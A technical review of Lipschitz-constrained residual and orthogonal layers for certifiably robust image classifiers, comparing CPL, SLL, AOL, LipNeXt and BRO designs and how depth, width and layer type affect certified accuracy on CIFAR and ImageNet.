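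Other results fit this reading. Xiao and colleagues needed only orthogonal initial filters to train plain networks of 10,000 layers, and the LOT networks, whose performance stayed level out to 40 layers, started from the identity. Hu and colleagues describe their block as a re-parameterized convolution and name DiracNet, a 2017 design for training very deep networks without skip connections, among its predecessors. To settle the matter, they would need to train a plain GloRo network whose filters start at the identity, with a learning rate chosen separately for each depth. If it trained at 18 blocks, the skip path would be only a convenient way to write the starting point and the step size. They report neither this control nor gradient norms.

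### Why more blocks add so little

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) note in a follow-up, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, that LiResNet gains little beyond about a dozen blocks, and that even at that depth it lacks the capacity to overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suggest that slight looseness in each layer's bound compounds with depth, so that a very deep network ends up over-regularized.

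Power iteration gives the norm of each linear residual block almost exactly, so the looseness in the network's bound must arise between blocks, whose most-stretched directions need not line up. This looseness is a form of gradient attenuation, and GloRo permits it because it leaves the smaller singular values free. In Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the bound was up to 1.4 times too large over eight layers. As a rough estimate, if the looseness grew at the same rate, the bound for a 40-layer network could be about 6 times too large.

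The follow-up also contains evidence that compounding is not the whole explanation. With generated images in the training data, adding 8 dense layers before the last layer raised a 12-block LiResNet's certified accuracy from 70.0% to 73.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.5% to 43.6% on CIFAR-100. Dense layers also multiply the Lipschitz bound and can be misaligned, yet these eight helped more than 24 extra convolution blocks had. Sixteen helped only slightly more than eight. The dense layers add tens of millions of weights, so they may help more by making the network larger than by making it deeper.

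Replacing the 8 dense layers with an exactly orthogonal linear residual layer raised certified accuracy by a further 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. The layer orthogonalizes the matrix I + V, where V holds the parameters, using a Cholesky decomposition, which gives the same result as making the rows perpendicular one after another. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, where only the type of dense layer changed, these layers and layers built with the matrix exponential both reached 78.1%, while Cayley layers reached 77.2% and ordinary dense layers under GloRo reached 77.0%.

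Unconstrained dense layers trail orthogonal ones by about a point at most on CIFAR-10, so GloRo must bring them fairly close to orthogonal by the end of training. According to Hu and colleagues, this takes more training steps, partly because power iteration is less reliable on large matrices. Nobody ran the same comparison on the convolutions. The follow-up kept GloRo for them because orthogonalizing them would have required a Fourier transform of every feature map. The original paper states that GloRo worked better than orthogonal convolutions in LiResNet but gives no figures.

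The plateau remained after both papers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write in *LipNeXt* that the gains from deeper and larger certified networks, including LiResNet, still "plateau quickly as model size increases". Their design returns to exactly orthogonal matrices, updates them directly instead of through stored parameters, and replaces convolutions with shifts of the feature map. They report that its accuracy keeps rising up to billions of parameters.

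## Residual layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

The linear residual block keeps its activation outside the sum and relies on the training loss to limit its Lipschitz constant. Another family of residual layers puts the activation back inside the branch and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any weights. Laurent Meunier and colleagues introduced the first of these, the convex potential layer (CPL), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*.

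### Deriving the layer from a gradient flow

A residual block computes x + F(x), which looks like one short time step of a point moving with velocity F(x). Whether two such points move apart depends only on the symmetric part of F's Jacobian, because vᵀAv = 0 for every vector v when A is antisymmetric (Aᵀ = −A). One way to stop distances growing is to make the Jacobian antisymmetric, so that the points rotate and the distance between them stays constant. SOC's exponential follows this motion exactly, and the Cayley transform approximates it. But Meunier and colleagues show that a function whose Jacobian is antisymmetric everywhere must be linear, up to a constant, so any nonlinearity has to come from the symmetric part.

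For that part they let the point move downhill on a convex function f, with velocity −∇f(x). Two points x and z moving this way satisfy

d/dt ½‖x − z‖² = −⟨x − z, ∇f(x) − ∇f(z)⟩ ≤ 0,

because the inner product is never negative for a convex function.

A network has to take finite steps, x − h∇f(x), and a step that is too long can overshoot the bottom of a valley and land further up the other side. Suppose ∇f is L-Lipschitz. The inner product is then at least ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(z)‖²/L, and expanding the squared distance after one step gives

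‖x′ − z′‖² ≤ ‖x − z‖² − h(2/L − h) · ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(z)‖².

The distance can't grow as long as h is at most 2/L.

Now take f(x) = ½ Σ max(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ, 0)². Its gradient is Wσ(Wᵀx + b), where the vectors wᵢ are the columns of W and σ is ReLU. This gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖W‖², the square of W's largest singular value. Taking the longest safe step gives the convex potential layer:

y = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wσ(Wᵀx + b).

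(W here is the transpose of the W in the formula given earlier with the Householder activation.) Meunier and colleagues estimate ‖W‖ by power iteration, with one iteration per training step and 100 before certification.

### Which gradients keep their length

The Jacobian gives a second proof of the bound and also shows what the layer does to gradients. At a given input it is

J = I − (2/‖W‖²) · WDWᵀ,

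where D is diagonal, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For any vector v of length 1,

vᵀJv = 1 − (2/‖W‖²) · Σ dᵢ(wᵢᵀv)².

The sum lies between 0 and ‖Wᵀv‖², which is at most ‖W‖², so vᵀJv lies between −1 and 1. Because J is symmetric, its eigenvalues also lie in that range. Its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so none exceeds 1.

Because J is symmetric, backpropagation multiplies the length of a gradient component along an eigenvector by |λ|, where λ is the eigenvalue. The component keeps its length if λ is 1 or −1 and shrinks otherwise. Directions perpendicular to the columns of all active units have eigenvalue 1, since the residual branch contributes nothing there. The layer reflects directions that the active units alone stretch by the full ‖W‖, so these have eigenvalue −1.

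Suppose the columns of W are perpendicular and one of them is s times as long as the longest. The layer multiplies the input's component along that column by 1 − 2s² when the column's unit is on, and leaves it unchanged when the unit is off.

| s | Effect on a positive component u (no bias) | Gradient kept, CPL | Gradient kept, spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | halved | 0.5 | 0.5 |
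| 0.71 | set to 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | reversed and shortened to 0.62u | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| 1 | reversed to −u | 1 | 1 |

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, describe CPL as the residual version of spectral normalization and write that its structure handles vanishing gradients better. According to the table, this is true for weak columns, where spectral normalization destroys the gradient and CPL preserves it. It is false for columns longer than half the maximum, except those at the maximum. At s = 0.71, for example, the layer is a mirrored ReLU.

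The simplest example of uneven singular values is a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix W with entries 1 and 0.5. The layer maps x₁ to −|x₁|, which preserves the length of the gradient along that coordinate. It halves x₂ when x₂ is positive and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If x₂ is positive in half of the layers, the gradient along this direction shrinks to about a millionth after 40 layers, as fast as it does with ReLU between orthogonal layers. The skip path alone doesn't prevent this, because the branch subtracts from the skip path's output.

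### An orthogonal layer with an absolute value

If W is a square orthogonal matrix, ‖W‖ is 1. Leave out the bias and multiply the layer by Wᵀ:

Wᵀy = Wᵀx − 2σ(Wᵀx) = −|Wᵀx|,

since u − 2max(u, 0) equals −|u| for any number u. The residual layer is therefore a plain orthogonal layer in disguise. It rotates the input by Wᵀ, takes the absolute value of every coordinate, changes the signs and rotates back. The absolute value also keeps the gradient's full length. The linearity theorem of Anil and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it covers only monotonic activations. LipNeXt also uses an absolute value as its activation.

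The columns of W need only be perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so W can have fewer columns than rows. MaxMin is an example. Its W has one column for each pair of values (a, b), with −1/√2 at a, 1/√2 at b and zeros elsewhere. If W has more columns than rows, the columns can't all be perpendicular, and some gradients must shrink at some inputs.

Stacking layers of this kind lets a network represent maps that a single layer cannot. With all its units on, a layer multiplies its input by a symmetric matrix. No single symmetric matrix rotates a plane by 90°, but a product of two can, because every rotation is a product of two reflections. Meunier and colleagues state that some 1-Lipschitz linear maps cannot be built from linear steps of this type at any depth, but this appears to be a mistake. The singular value decomposition splits any such map into an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal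 one with entries between 0 and 1, and another orthogonal matrix. Every orthogonal matrix is a product of two symmetric orthogonal ones, so five steps are enough.

### A separate scale for each column

CPL divides every column by the same number, ‖W‖², so the strongest direction sets the step for all the others. Araujo and colleagues replace this number with a diagonal matrix T:

y = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b).

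The layer is 1-Lipschitz if T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. The proof is nearly the same as before. Under that condition WT^(−1/2) has no singular value above 1, so WT⁻¹DWᵀ has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and the Jacobian I − 2WT⁻¹DWᵀ has eigenvalues between −1 and 1. Finding such a T is a semidefinite programming (SDP) problem, which would be too slow to solve numerically at every training step. Araujo and colleagues use a formula instead, and call the result an SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL):

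Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢᵀwⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ,

with one learned positive number qᵢ per column. The formula is valid because of Gershgorin's circle theorem, which places every eigenvalue of a matrix within a certain distance of some diagonal entry, namely the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. With this T, each diagonal entry of the rescaled T − WᵀW is at least as large as that sum, so no eigenvalue can fall below zero.

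In the example with 1 and 0.5 on the diagonal, T has entries 1 and 0.25. The second coordinate is now x₂ − 2max(x₂, 0), or −|x₂|, which preserves the length of the gradient. The diagonal scaling thus removes the gradient loss caused by columns of unequal length.

SLL doesn't repair the gradient loss caused by overlapping columns. For two columns of length 1 with an inner product of 0.6 and both q's set to 1, both entries of T and ‖W‖² equal 1.6, so SLL and CPL coincide. With both units on, one direction keeps its gradient and the other keeps half. With many overlapping columns, SLL's formula can be worse than CPL's. For 100 columns of length 1 whose inner products are 0.04 or −0.04 with random signs, each entry of T is about 5 when all the q's are 1, while ‖W‖² is only about 1.8. Training can adjust the q's, but the largest entry of a valid T can't be smaller than ‖W‖², so any gain over CPL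 has to come from smaller entries for the weaker columns.

When all the q's are equal, this T is also the scaling in Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), which compute WT^(−1/2)x + b without a skip connection. Araujo and colleagues prove that AOL's scaling brings the weights closest to orthogonal among the scalings that Gershgorin's theorem can certify in this direct way.

### What the depth experiments found

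Meunier and colleagues designed and trained four sizes of network, and Araujo and colleagues trained the same four sizes with SLL. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Size | Convolutional layers × channels | Dense layers | Parameters (SLL) | CIFAR-10, CPL | CIFAR-10, SLL | CIFAR-100, CPL | CIFAR-100, SLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 20 × 45 | 7 | 41 million | 62.3 | 62.8 | 29.9 | 34.8 |
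| M | 30 × 60 | 10 | 78 million | 63.3 | 63.7 | 31.1 | 35.8 |
| L | 90 × 60 | 15 | 118 million | 63.9 | 64.2 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| XL | 120 × 70 | 15 | 236 million | 64.4 | 64.8 | 33.4 | 36.7 |

Certified accuracy does not fall as the networks get deeper, even at 120 convolutional layers, whereas plain SOC and BCOP networks had lost much of theirs by 40. But the gains are small. On CIFAR-10, six times as many convolutional layers and nearly six times as many parameters add about 2 points. The closest test of depth is the step from M to L, which triples the convolutional layers without adding channels, though it also adds five dense layers. This step adds 0.6 points with CPL and 0.5 with SLL. Part of the gain for CPL may come from the training settings. When Meunier and colleagues used batches of 64 images instead of 256, the L and XL networks both reached 64.2% on CIFAR-10, and S was only 1.3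 points behind.

Most of the added parameters aren't in the convolutions. If the 120 convolutions of the XL network have 3 × 3 filters and 70 channels on each side, they hold about 5 million weights, or 2% of the total. The dense layers must hold nearly all the rest. (The listed sizes don't fully explain the parameter counts, since L and XL have the same number and width of dense layers but XL has twice as many parameters.)

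On CIFAR-10, the XL network has 78.5% clean accuracy with CPL and 73.3% with SLL, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 33.0% with CPL and 47.1% with SLL. Differences in training probably explain much of this. Meunier and colleagues trained the CPL networks for 200 epochs, while Araujo and colleagues trained the SLL networks for 1,000 and used a loss with a larger margin offset and a low temperature. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of SLL's diagonal scaling.

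The SLL figures above are corrected. In the original code, Araujo and colleagues added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ in the denominator of T to avoid dividing by zero. Where the q's were tiny, this made the entries of T too small, so the layers could stretch distances. Hu and colleagues found the error. With the error fixed, the XL network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 65.8% to 64.8% at radius 36/255 and from 51.3% to 47.1% at 108/255. Prach and Lampert's largest AOL network does better at 108/255, with 49.0%. The correction covers only the two CIFAR datasets, so the SLL scores for Tiny-ImageNet still come from the faulty code.

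Meunier and colleagues also trained CPL networks with 100, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 convolutional layers, each 30 channels wide, without batch normalization or gradient clipping. All of them trained, although the deepest took a few epochs to start improving, and the extra depth did not improve accuracy. The paper reports only clean accuracy for these networks, so the results don't show whether certificates became looser with depth.

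Meunier and colleagues note that their CPL layers only bound the Lipschitz constant, whereas Cayley and SOC layers preserve norms. A CPL network's certificate may therefore be looser, because the network's actual Lipschitz constant may be smaller than the bound. Their attack results are consistent with this. Their smallest CPL network certifies 62.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255 and a 10-layer SOC network certifies 62.0%, but the CPL network is more than 10 points more accurate under an attack of radius 0.8. The attack ran for only 10 steps, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

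### SLL inside LiResNet

In 2023, Hu and colleagues tested whether SLL's accuracy comes from the layer or from the size of the networks that use it. Their LiResNet built from SLL layers, with 12 blocks and 512 channels, reached 59.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 30.2% on CIFAR-100. Their own linear residual blocks, trained with GloRo at 12 blocks and only 256 channels, had reached 66.3% and 37.8%. They inferred that SLL's best published scores come from the size of its networks.

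Size is part of the explanation, but the kind of layer may matter as much as the number of weights. Twelve convolutions with 512 channels and 3 × 3 filters hold about 28 million weights, not far from the 41 million in the smallest SLL network, which scores 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 higher on CIFAR-100. That SLL network keeps nearly all its weights in dense layers, and Hu and colleagues found that adding dense layers helped LiResNet more than adding convolutions did. The training recipe could also account for some of the gap, since Hu and colleagues developed theirs for GloRo networks. A fair test would use the same dense layers with both kinds of block and tune the loss for each.

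### Signal decay at the start of training

Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, studied AOL and SLL layers with randomly initialized weights. They proved that the variance of a layer's output depends only on the dimensions of the weight matrix, not on the variance of the weights. They also concluded that deep networks of this kind always decay to zero.

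The first result follows from the scaling. If every weight becomes ten times larger, T becomes a hundred times larger, and WT^(−1/2) doesn't change. Starting with larger weights, the usual remedy for a shrinking signal, therefore has no effect.

A rough calculation explains the decay. In a 512 × 512 matrix of independent Gaussian weights, scaled so that each column has a length of about 1, two columns typically have an inner product of about 0.035 in absolute value. Each entry of T is the sum of 511 of these and the column's own squared length, which comes to about 19. An AOL layer therefore shrinks a random vector to 1/√19 of its length, or 23%. An SLL layer with equal q's divides only its branch by 19, so it changes its input little. For CPL, ‖W‖² is about 4, and with half the units active the layer keeps 11/16 of the squared length. The same factors apply to a gradient in a random direction.

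| Layer | Length kept per layer | After 12 layers | After 120 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 23% | 0.000002% | practically 0 |
| CPL | 83% | 11% | 0.00000002% |
| SLL | 95% | 54% | 0.2% |

The skip path helps a lot, but 120 random layers would still erase most of the signal. Orthogonal layers don't have this problem. AOL layers avoid it if the columns of their weight matrices start out perpendicular, because each entry of T then equals the squared length of its column. "Always" should therefore be read as applying to independent random weights.

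The calculated loss of 17% of the signal at every layer should have prevented the 1,000-layer CPL networks from training at all, but they did train. Their starting weights may have differed from the ones assumed here, or the directions that matter for the task may have lost less signal than random ones. Measuring the gradient norm at each layer would settle the question.

### Residual branches with several layers

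CPL and SLL have a single activation in the branch, while an ordinary ResNet block has two or more layers there. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas et al., 2025) extends the approach to longer branches. Its block computes Ax + Bw, where w is the output of several weight matrices C₁, C₂ and so on, each followed by an activation.

Whether the block meets its Lipschitz bound comes down to whether one large symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue. They factor this matrix as LDLᵀ, where L is triangular with ones on its diagonal and D consists of blocks along the diagonal. The large matrix passes the test exactly when every block of D does. The blocks give one condition per weight matrix, and the network meets each of them by passing a free matrix W through the formula

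γW(αI + WᵀW)^(−1/2),

which turns a singular value s into γs/√(α + s²). The result is always below the limit γ.

For ReLU and a bound of 1, the first block of D is I − AᵀA. If the skip path is an exact identity, this block is zero, and because D can have no negative eigenvalues, the rest of its row must be zero too. With one activation in the branch, the rest of the row is C₁ᵀΛ + B, where Λ is a positive diagonal matrix. This is zero if B = −C₁ᵀΛ, which is the form of CPL and SLL. With two or more activations, C₁ᵀΛ and B are in different blocks of the row and must both be zero, so the branch disappears. Under this certificate, a block with a longer branch must therefore weaken its skip path if the branch is to be nonzero. Over many blocks, the skip paths then carry less and less of the gradient, and the branches must carry the rest.

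Juston and colleagues compared residual and plain versions of their network with AOL, orthogonal, SLL and Sandwich layers on 121 classification datasets from the UCI repository, all tabular rather than images. Every network had four hidden layers. They report gains of 3% to 13% for the residual version over SLL, mainly at the larger certified radii. At a radius of 36/255, the residual version had higher certified accuracy than SLL on 81 of the 121 datasets, but the median difference was only 1.2 percentage points. The two didn't differ significantly in clean accuracy. Sandwich layers ranked first in certified accuracy at every radius.

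Four hidden layers are too few to show how these blocks behave with depth. Juston and colleagues write that adding layers did not change the rankings, and list numerical instability in deep residual networks as a limitation of the method. They report no image results because they found training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet computationally prohibitive. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization* (January 2026) studies how to initialize such networks, and cites the decay in AOL and SLL networks as the problem to avoid.

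## Depth against width in networks of equal size

SLL's parameter count grew nearly sixfold as its networks deepened from 20 to 120 convolutional layers, so the two-point gain on CIFAR-10 could have come from either the extra layers or the extra parameters. Most tables that compare depths have this problem. A 40-layer LipConvnet has more than twice as many parameters as a 5-layer one, and each block added to LiResNet adds another filter. Bubeck and Sellke's result on capacity, which Hu and colleagues cited in their follow-up to LiResNet, suggests that a deeper network may certify more images just because it has more parameters.

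A cleaner test fixes the number of parameters and changes only the depth and width. When all the layers are square matrices, the parameter count is proportional to the depth times the square of the width, so quadrupling the depth at equal size requires halving the width. *LipNeXt*, from January 2026, includes such a test at a billion parameters.

### The LipNeXt block

A LipNeXt block takes an image's features, with C channels at each grid position, and computes

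z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b).

R and M are orthogonal C × C matrices that mix the channels at each position. The vector p holds one learned number per position, which lets the network treat positions differently, and b is a bias. S shifts four groups of channels, each a sixteenth of the total, by one position up, down, left and right respectively. Values shifted off the grid re-enter on the opposite side, and the remaining three quarters of the channels are not shifted. Because R and Rᵀ surround the shift, each block can shift a different mixture of channels. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

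Every step has an orthogonal Jacobian, so the block preserves the gradient norm exactly. LipNeXt is a plain network with no skip connections, since p is the same for every image and carries none of the input forward. Hu and colleagues initialize R and M as orthonormal matrices but don't say whether these are random or the identity. If both were the identity, a block would still shift a quarter of the channels and take the absolute value of three quarters of them.

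LipNeXt calls its design convolution-free, but RᵀSR is an orthogonal convolution. Let Pᵢ be the matrix that keeps the channels shifted by sᵢ and zeroes the others. The output at position α is the sum of RᵀPᵢR·x(α − sᵢ) over the five groups, which is a convolution with a cross-shaped 3 × 3 filter. LipNeXt avoids the extra computation of the usual constructions because it needs only matrix multiplications and copying.

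The partial absolute value generalizes MaxMin. Rotating a pair (a, b) by 45° gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives the pair's maximum and minimum. A network with absolute values on half the channels can compute anything a MaxMin network can, because the neighbouring matrices can include the rotations. On CIFAR-10, networks with 32 blocks and 2,048 channels reached 72.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 with MaxMin, 72.9% with absolute values on half the channels, 73.2% with them on three quarters and 72.5% with them on all channels.

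The shifts matter far more. The same network certified 53.6% of images without them and 67.4% with every channel shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel erases information about where a feature came from.

### Why a shift

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that filter each channel separately, with a stride of 1 and circular padding (the filter wraps around the border). Such a convolution preserves the length of every input if and only if each channel's filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A length-preserving convolution of this kind can therefore only shift each channel and possibly flip its sign.

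The columns of the convolution's matrix are shifted copies of the filter, and they must be perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose a one-dimensional filter has several nonzero entries, the first equal to a and the last equal to b, m positions apart. The filter and a copy shifted by m are both nonzero at only one position, where one has a and the other has b. Their inner product is ab, which isn't zero, so the columns aren't perpendicular. The filter must then have exactly one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1 because the filter has length 1. The same argument works in two dimensions if we order the entries row by row.

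The theorem also requires an image large enough that shifted copies of the filter don't overlap again by wrapping around the edges. The theorem fails on a ring of three positions, where the filter (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) preserves length but has three nonzero entries. For a k × k filter, an image at least 2k − 1 positions wide in both directions prevents this overlap, so the theorem holds for 3 × 3 filters on any grid of 5 × 5 or more. Hu and colleagues omit the condition. They use the Fourier transform to derive 1 ≤ N, where N is the number of nonzero entries, and then treat this as an equality.

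The theorem does not apply to convolutions that mix channels, so BCOP and SOC can have richer filters. In LipNeXt, R and M mix the channels instead.

Zero padding would break length preservation, since values shifted past the edge are lost. Without p, zero padding still did slightly better than circular padding on CIFAR-10 (72.4% against 72.1%), apparently because the zeros mark the border. With p, circular padding did better (73.2% against 72.6%).

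### Keeping the matrices orthogonal

The optimizer rotates R and M directly, multiplying each by exp(A) at every step. The antisymmetric matrix A is usually small, because large networks need learning rates of around 0.001. When its Frobenius norm is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues approximate exp(A) by I + A + A²/2. In a plane that turns by θ, this approximation multiplies a vector's squared length by 1 + θ⁴/4. At the threshold, a thousand steps would lengthen a vector by at most 0.02%. For larger updates, they add one or two more terms or use the full exponential.

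The errors can accumulate, so once per epoch the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Skipping this reset lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 points. Hu and colleagues also train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Brau and colleagues caution that with reduced precision, whether the Lipschitz bound holds depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

Large networks are practical to train when each update takes little compute. On eight H100 graphics cards, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, while BRONet, an orthogonal network from Lai and colleagues with 86 million parameters, takes 10.5 minutes.

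### Adding width or adding depth

For the scaling tests, Hu and colleagues drew 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 1. This radius is seven times the usual 36/255 and requires a margin of 1.41. At a resolution of 224 × 224, it would let an attacker change every pixel value by about two thirds of a brightness level.

One series of networks kept 32 blocks and varied the width, and another kept 2,048 channels and varied the depth. A block with C channels stores about 2C² numbers, so networks from the two series can be matched roughly by size, as in each row below. Figures are certified accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

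| Parameters | 32 blocks, width varies | 2,048 channels, depth varies |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | width 1,024: 22.9 (40.5) | depth 8: 22.4 (30.7) |
| 128 million | width 1,456: 24.5 (43.5) | depth 16: 24.7 (43.5) |
| 256 million | width 2,048: 26.2 (45.8) | depth 32: 26.2 (45.8) |
| 512 million | width 2,896: 28.2 (48.5) | depth 64: 26.9 (47.0) |
| 1 billion | width 4,096: 30.0 (51.7) | depth 128: 26.8 (47.5) |

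Doubling the parameters by widening the network adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points each time, and the gains show no sign of shrinking. Doubling them by adding layers adds 2.3 points, then 1.5, then 0.7, and the last doubling subtracts 0.1. Adding layers helps about as much as adding channels up to 32 blocks and much less beyond that.

The clean accuracy of the 8-block network looks like a misprint, because its certified accuracy is 73% of its clean accuracy, compared with 56% to 58% for every other network in these tests.

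A direct comparison at a billion parameters gives a flatter curve:

| Blocks × channels | Certified | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8,192 | 28.6% | 49.5% |
| 16 × 5,792 | 29.2% | 50.4% |
| 32 × 4,096 | 30.0% | 51.7% |
| 64 × 2,896 | 29.6% | 51.2% |
| 128 × 2,048 | 28.9% | 50.1% |

The 128 × 2,048 network scores 26.8% in one table and 28.9% in the other, and Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 28.9% is right, going from 64 to 128 blocks at constant width added 2 points, and the results don't level off as they do in the previous table. At equal size, the 32-block network is ahead by 1.1 points if 28.9% is right and by 3.2 points if 26.8% is right.

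With the usual 50 validation images per class, the test set has 20,000 images, and the sampling error of one figure is about 0.3 points. The lead of 32 blocks over 64 could therefore be chance. The leads over 8 and 128 are less likely to be chance, though Hu and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs or say whether they tuned the learning rate for each combination of depth and width. A sixteenfold change of depth at constant size changes certified accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 7.1 points for a sixteenfold change of size at constant depth.

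The five networks are the same size but need different amounts of computation and memory to train. The forward pass takes about the same number of multiplications in all five, but updating each orthogonal matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its width. By that count, updates take four times as long for the 8-block network as for the 128-block one, but the 128-block network has to store four times as many intermediate values for backpropagation.

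Training time also affects size comparisons. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues trained every network for 24 hours on one graphics card. The second-largest size usually beat the largest because bigger networks complete fewer epochs in that time. The four sizes differ only in width, so they don't test depth.

### What limits very shallow and very deep shapes

Using too few blocks limits how far information can travel. In one LipNeXt block, a feature moves at most one position, horizontally or vertically. On a 16 × 16 grid, which LiResNet uses for CIFAR, an output position after 8 blocks can depend on 143 of the 256 positions, however wide the network is. After 16 blocks it can depend on all of them. Eight ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions would be enough for that, since they also move features diagonally, so the penalty for 8 blocks may be partly specific to LipNeXt.

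Very deep networks have narrower matrices, but they may perform worse because activations bring images closer together. The absolute value, for example, preserves the gradient's norm but maps 3 and −3 to the same number. If two images differ only in the sign of a channel, they become identical after this activation, and no later layer can separate them.

Consider a wide LipNeXt with random orthogonal matrices and no biases, and two inputs of equal length pointing in unrelated directions. By a rough calculation, the distance between them falls to about 30% of its starting value after 8 blocks, 11% after 32 and 3% after 128, although the gradient keeps its full length throughout. Extra width does not shrink the distance in this way. The certified radii of two images from different classes can't add up to more than the distance between their features, so a very deep network of this kind starts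 with little room for margins, and its matrices must be trained to keep the classes apart.

Prach and colleagues found that, in their networks of 26 convolutions, layers with a built-in skip path (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than layers without one. Layers that start as the identity (AOL and LOT) came next, ahead of BCOP and Cayley. They suspect that MaxMin reduces the variance of the features when it alternates with layers far from the identity. They found no sign of vanishing gradients in the layers that can shrink gradients, so at that depth, keeping images apart in the forward pass may matter more than preserving the gradient in the backward pass.

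LipNeXt has no skip path, yet it trained at 128 blocks and lost little accuracy. Plain SOC networks were already losing accuracy by 40 layers. LipNeXt differs from them in its updates, loss, width, activation and dataset, and Hu and colleagues didn't test which of these differences explains the result.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

For the full ImageNet dataset, Hu and colleagues kept 32 blocks and used all the extra parameters to increase width. They trained separate networks for the two radii. Dashes mark results they don't list.

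| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean (36/255 network) | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet, 2023 follow-up | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt, width 4,096 | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 21.1% |
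| LipNeXt, width 5,792 | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads by 3 points at radius 36/255. Its lead over BRONet trained with generated images is half a point, though it has more than 20 times as many parameters. It leads by 8 points at radius 1, but the only other model compared there is a small LiResNet. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet without generated images, so it may do better with them.

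The parameter count is higher than the number of free parameters. An orthogonal C × C matrix has only about C²/2 independent entries, and rotating channels within a group that shifts together doesn't change RᵀSR. After accounting for both, roughly 36% of the stored parameters are free, or about 0.75 billion in the largest network. This fraction is the same at every depth and width, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

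On the CIFAR datasets, the effects of size and overfitting are harder to separate. Doubling the width of a 32-block LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. A network of 512 million parameters trained with generated images reached 81.7% at 36/255. Certified accuracy depends strongly on the amount of data, with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert found a gain of about 5% from each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set.

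### Seven layer types in one network

If the shape of a network matters less than its size, how much does the type of layer matter? Lai and colleagues tested this while introducing their own, the block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer. From a free matrix V with fewer columns than rows, it computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

A block reflector orthogonal (BRO) matrix reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of a matrix V and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. If V has one column, the BRO matrix is a Householder reflection. For convolutions, the layer works separately at each frequency, as the Cayley layer does. It needs no iterative approximation, and inverting the small matrix VᵀV takes little compute. A BRO matrix is always symmetric, so some rotations need two layers, as with convex potential layers.

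Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the LiResNet architecture and trained every version with logit annealing and generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was:

| Backbone layer | Backbone layers | Total parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 million | 76.4% | 47.6% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68 million | 76.6% | 47.4% |
| SLL | 12 | 83 million | 76.8% | 47.6% |
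| Cayley | 6 | 68 million | 77.7% | 48.7% |
| Regularized (GloRo-style) | 12 | 83 million | 78.1% | 48.9% |
| SOC | 12 | 83 million | 78.2% | 48.9% |
| BRO | 12 | 68 million | 78.3% | 49.1% |

Networks with Cayley, regularized, SOC and BRO layers score within 0.6 points of each other on CIFAR-10. Depth varies along with layer type, because LOT, Cayley and Cholesky needed too much memory for 12 layers. Still, the Cayley network is only 0.6 points behind the BRO network, with half as many backbone layers and the same total size.

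The parameter counts help explain the small spread. They are consistent with 3 × 3 filters and 512 channels, which gives about 2.4 million weights per layer, or half that for BRO. Subtracting the backbone leaves about 55 million parameters in every version. At least two thirds of each network was therefore outside the layers that Lai and colleagues swapped, which limited how much a poor backbone could hurt performance.

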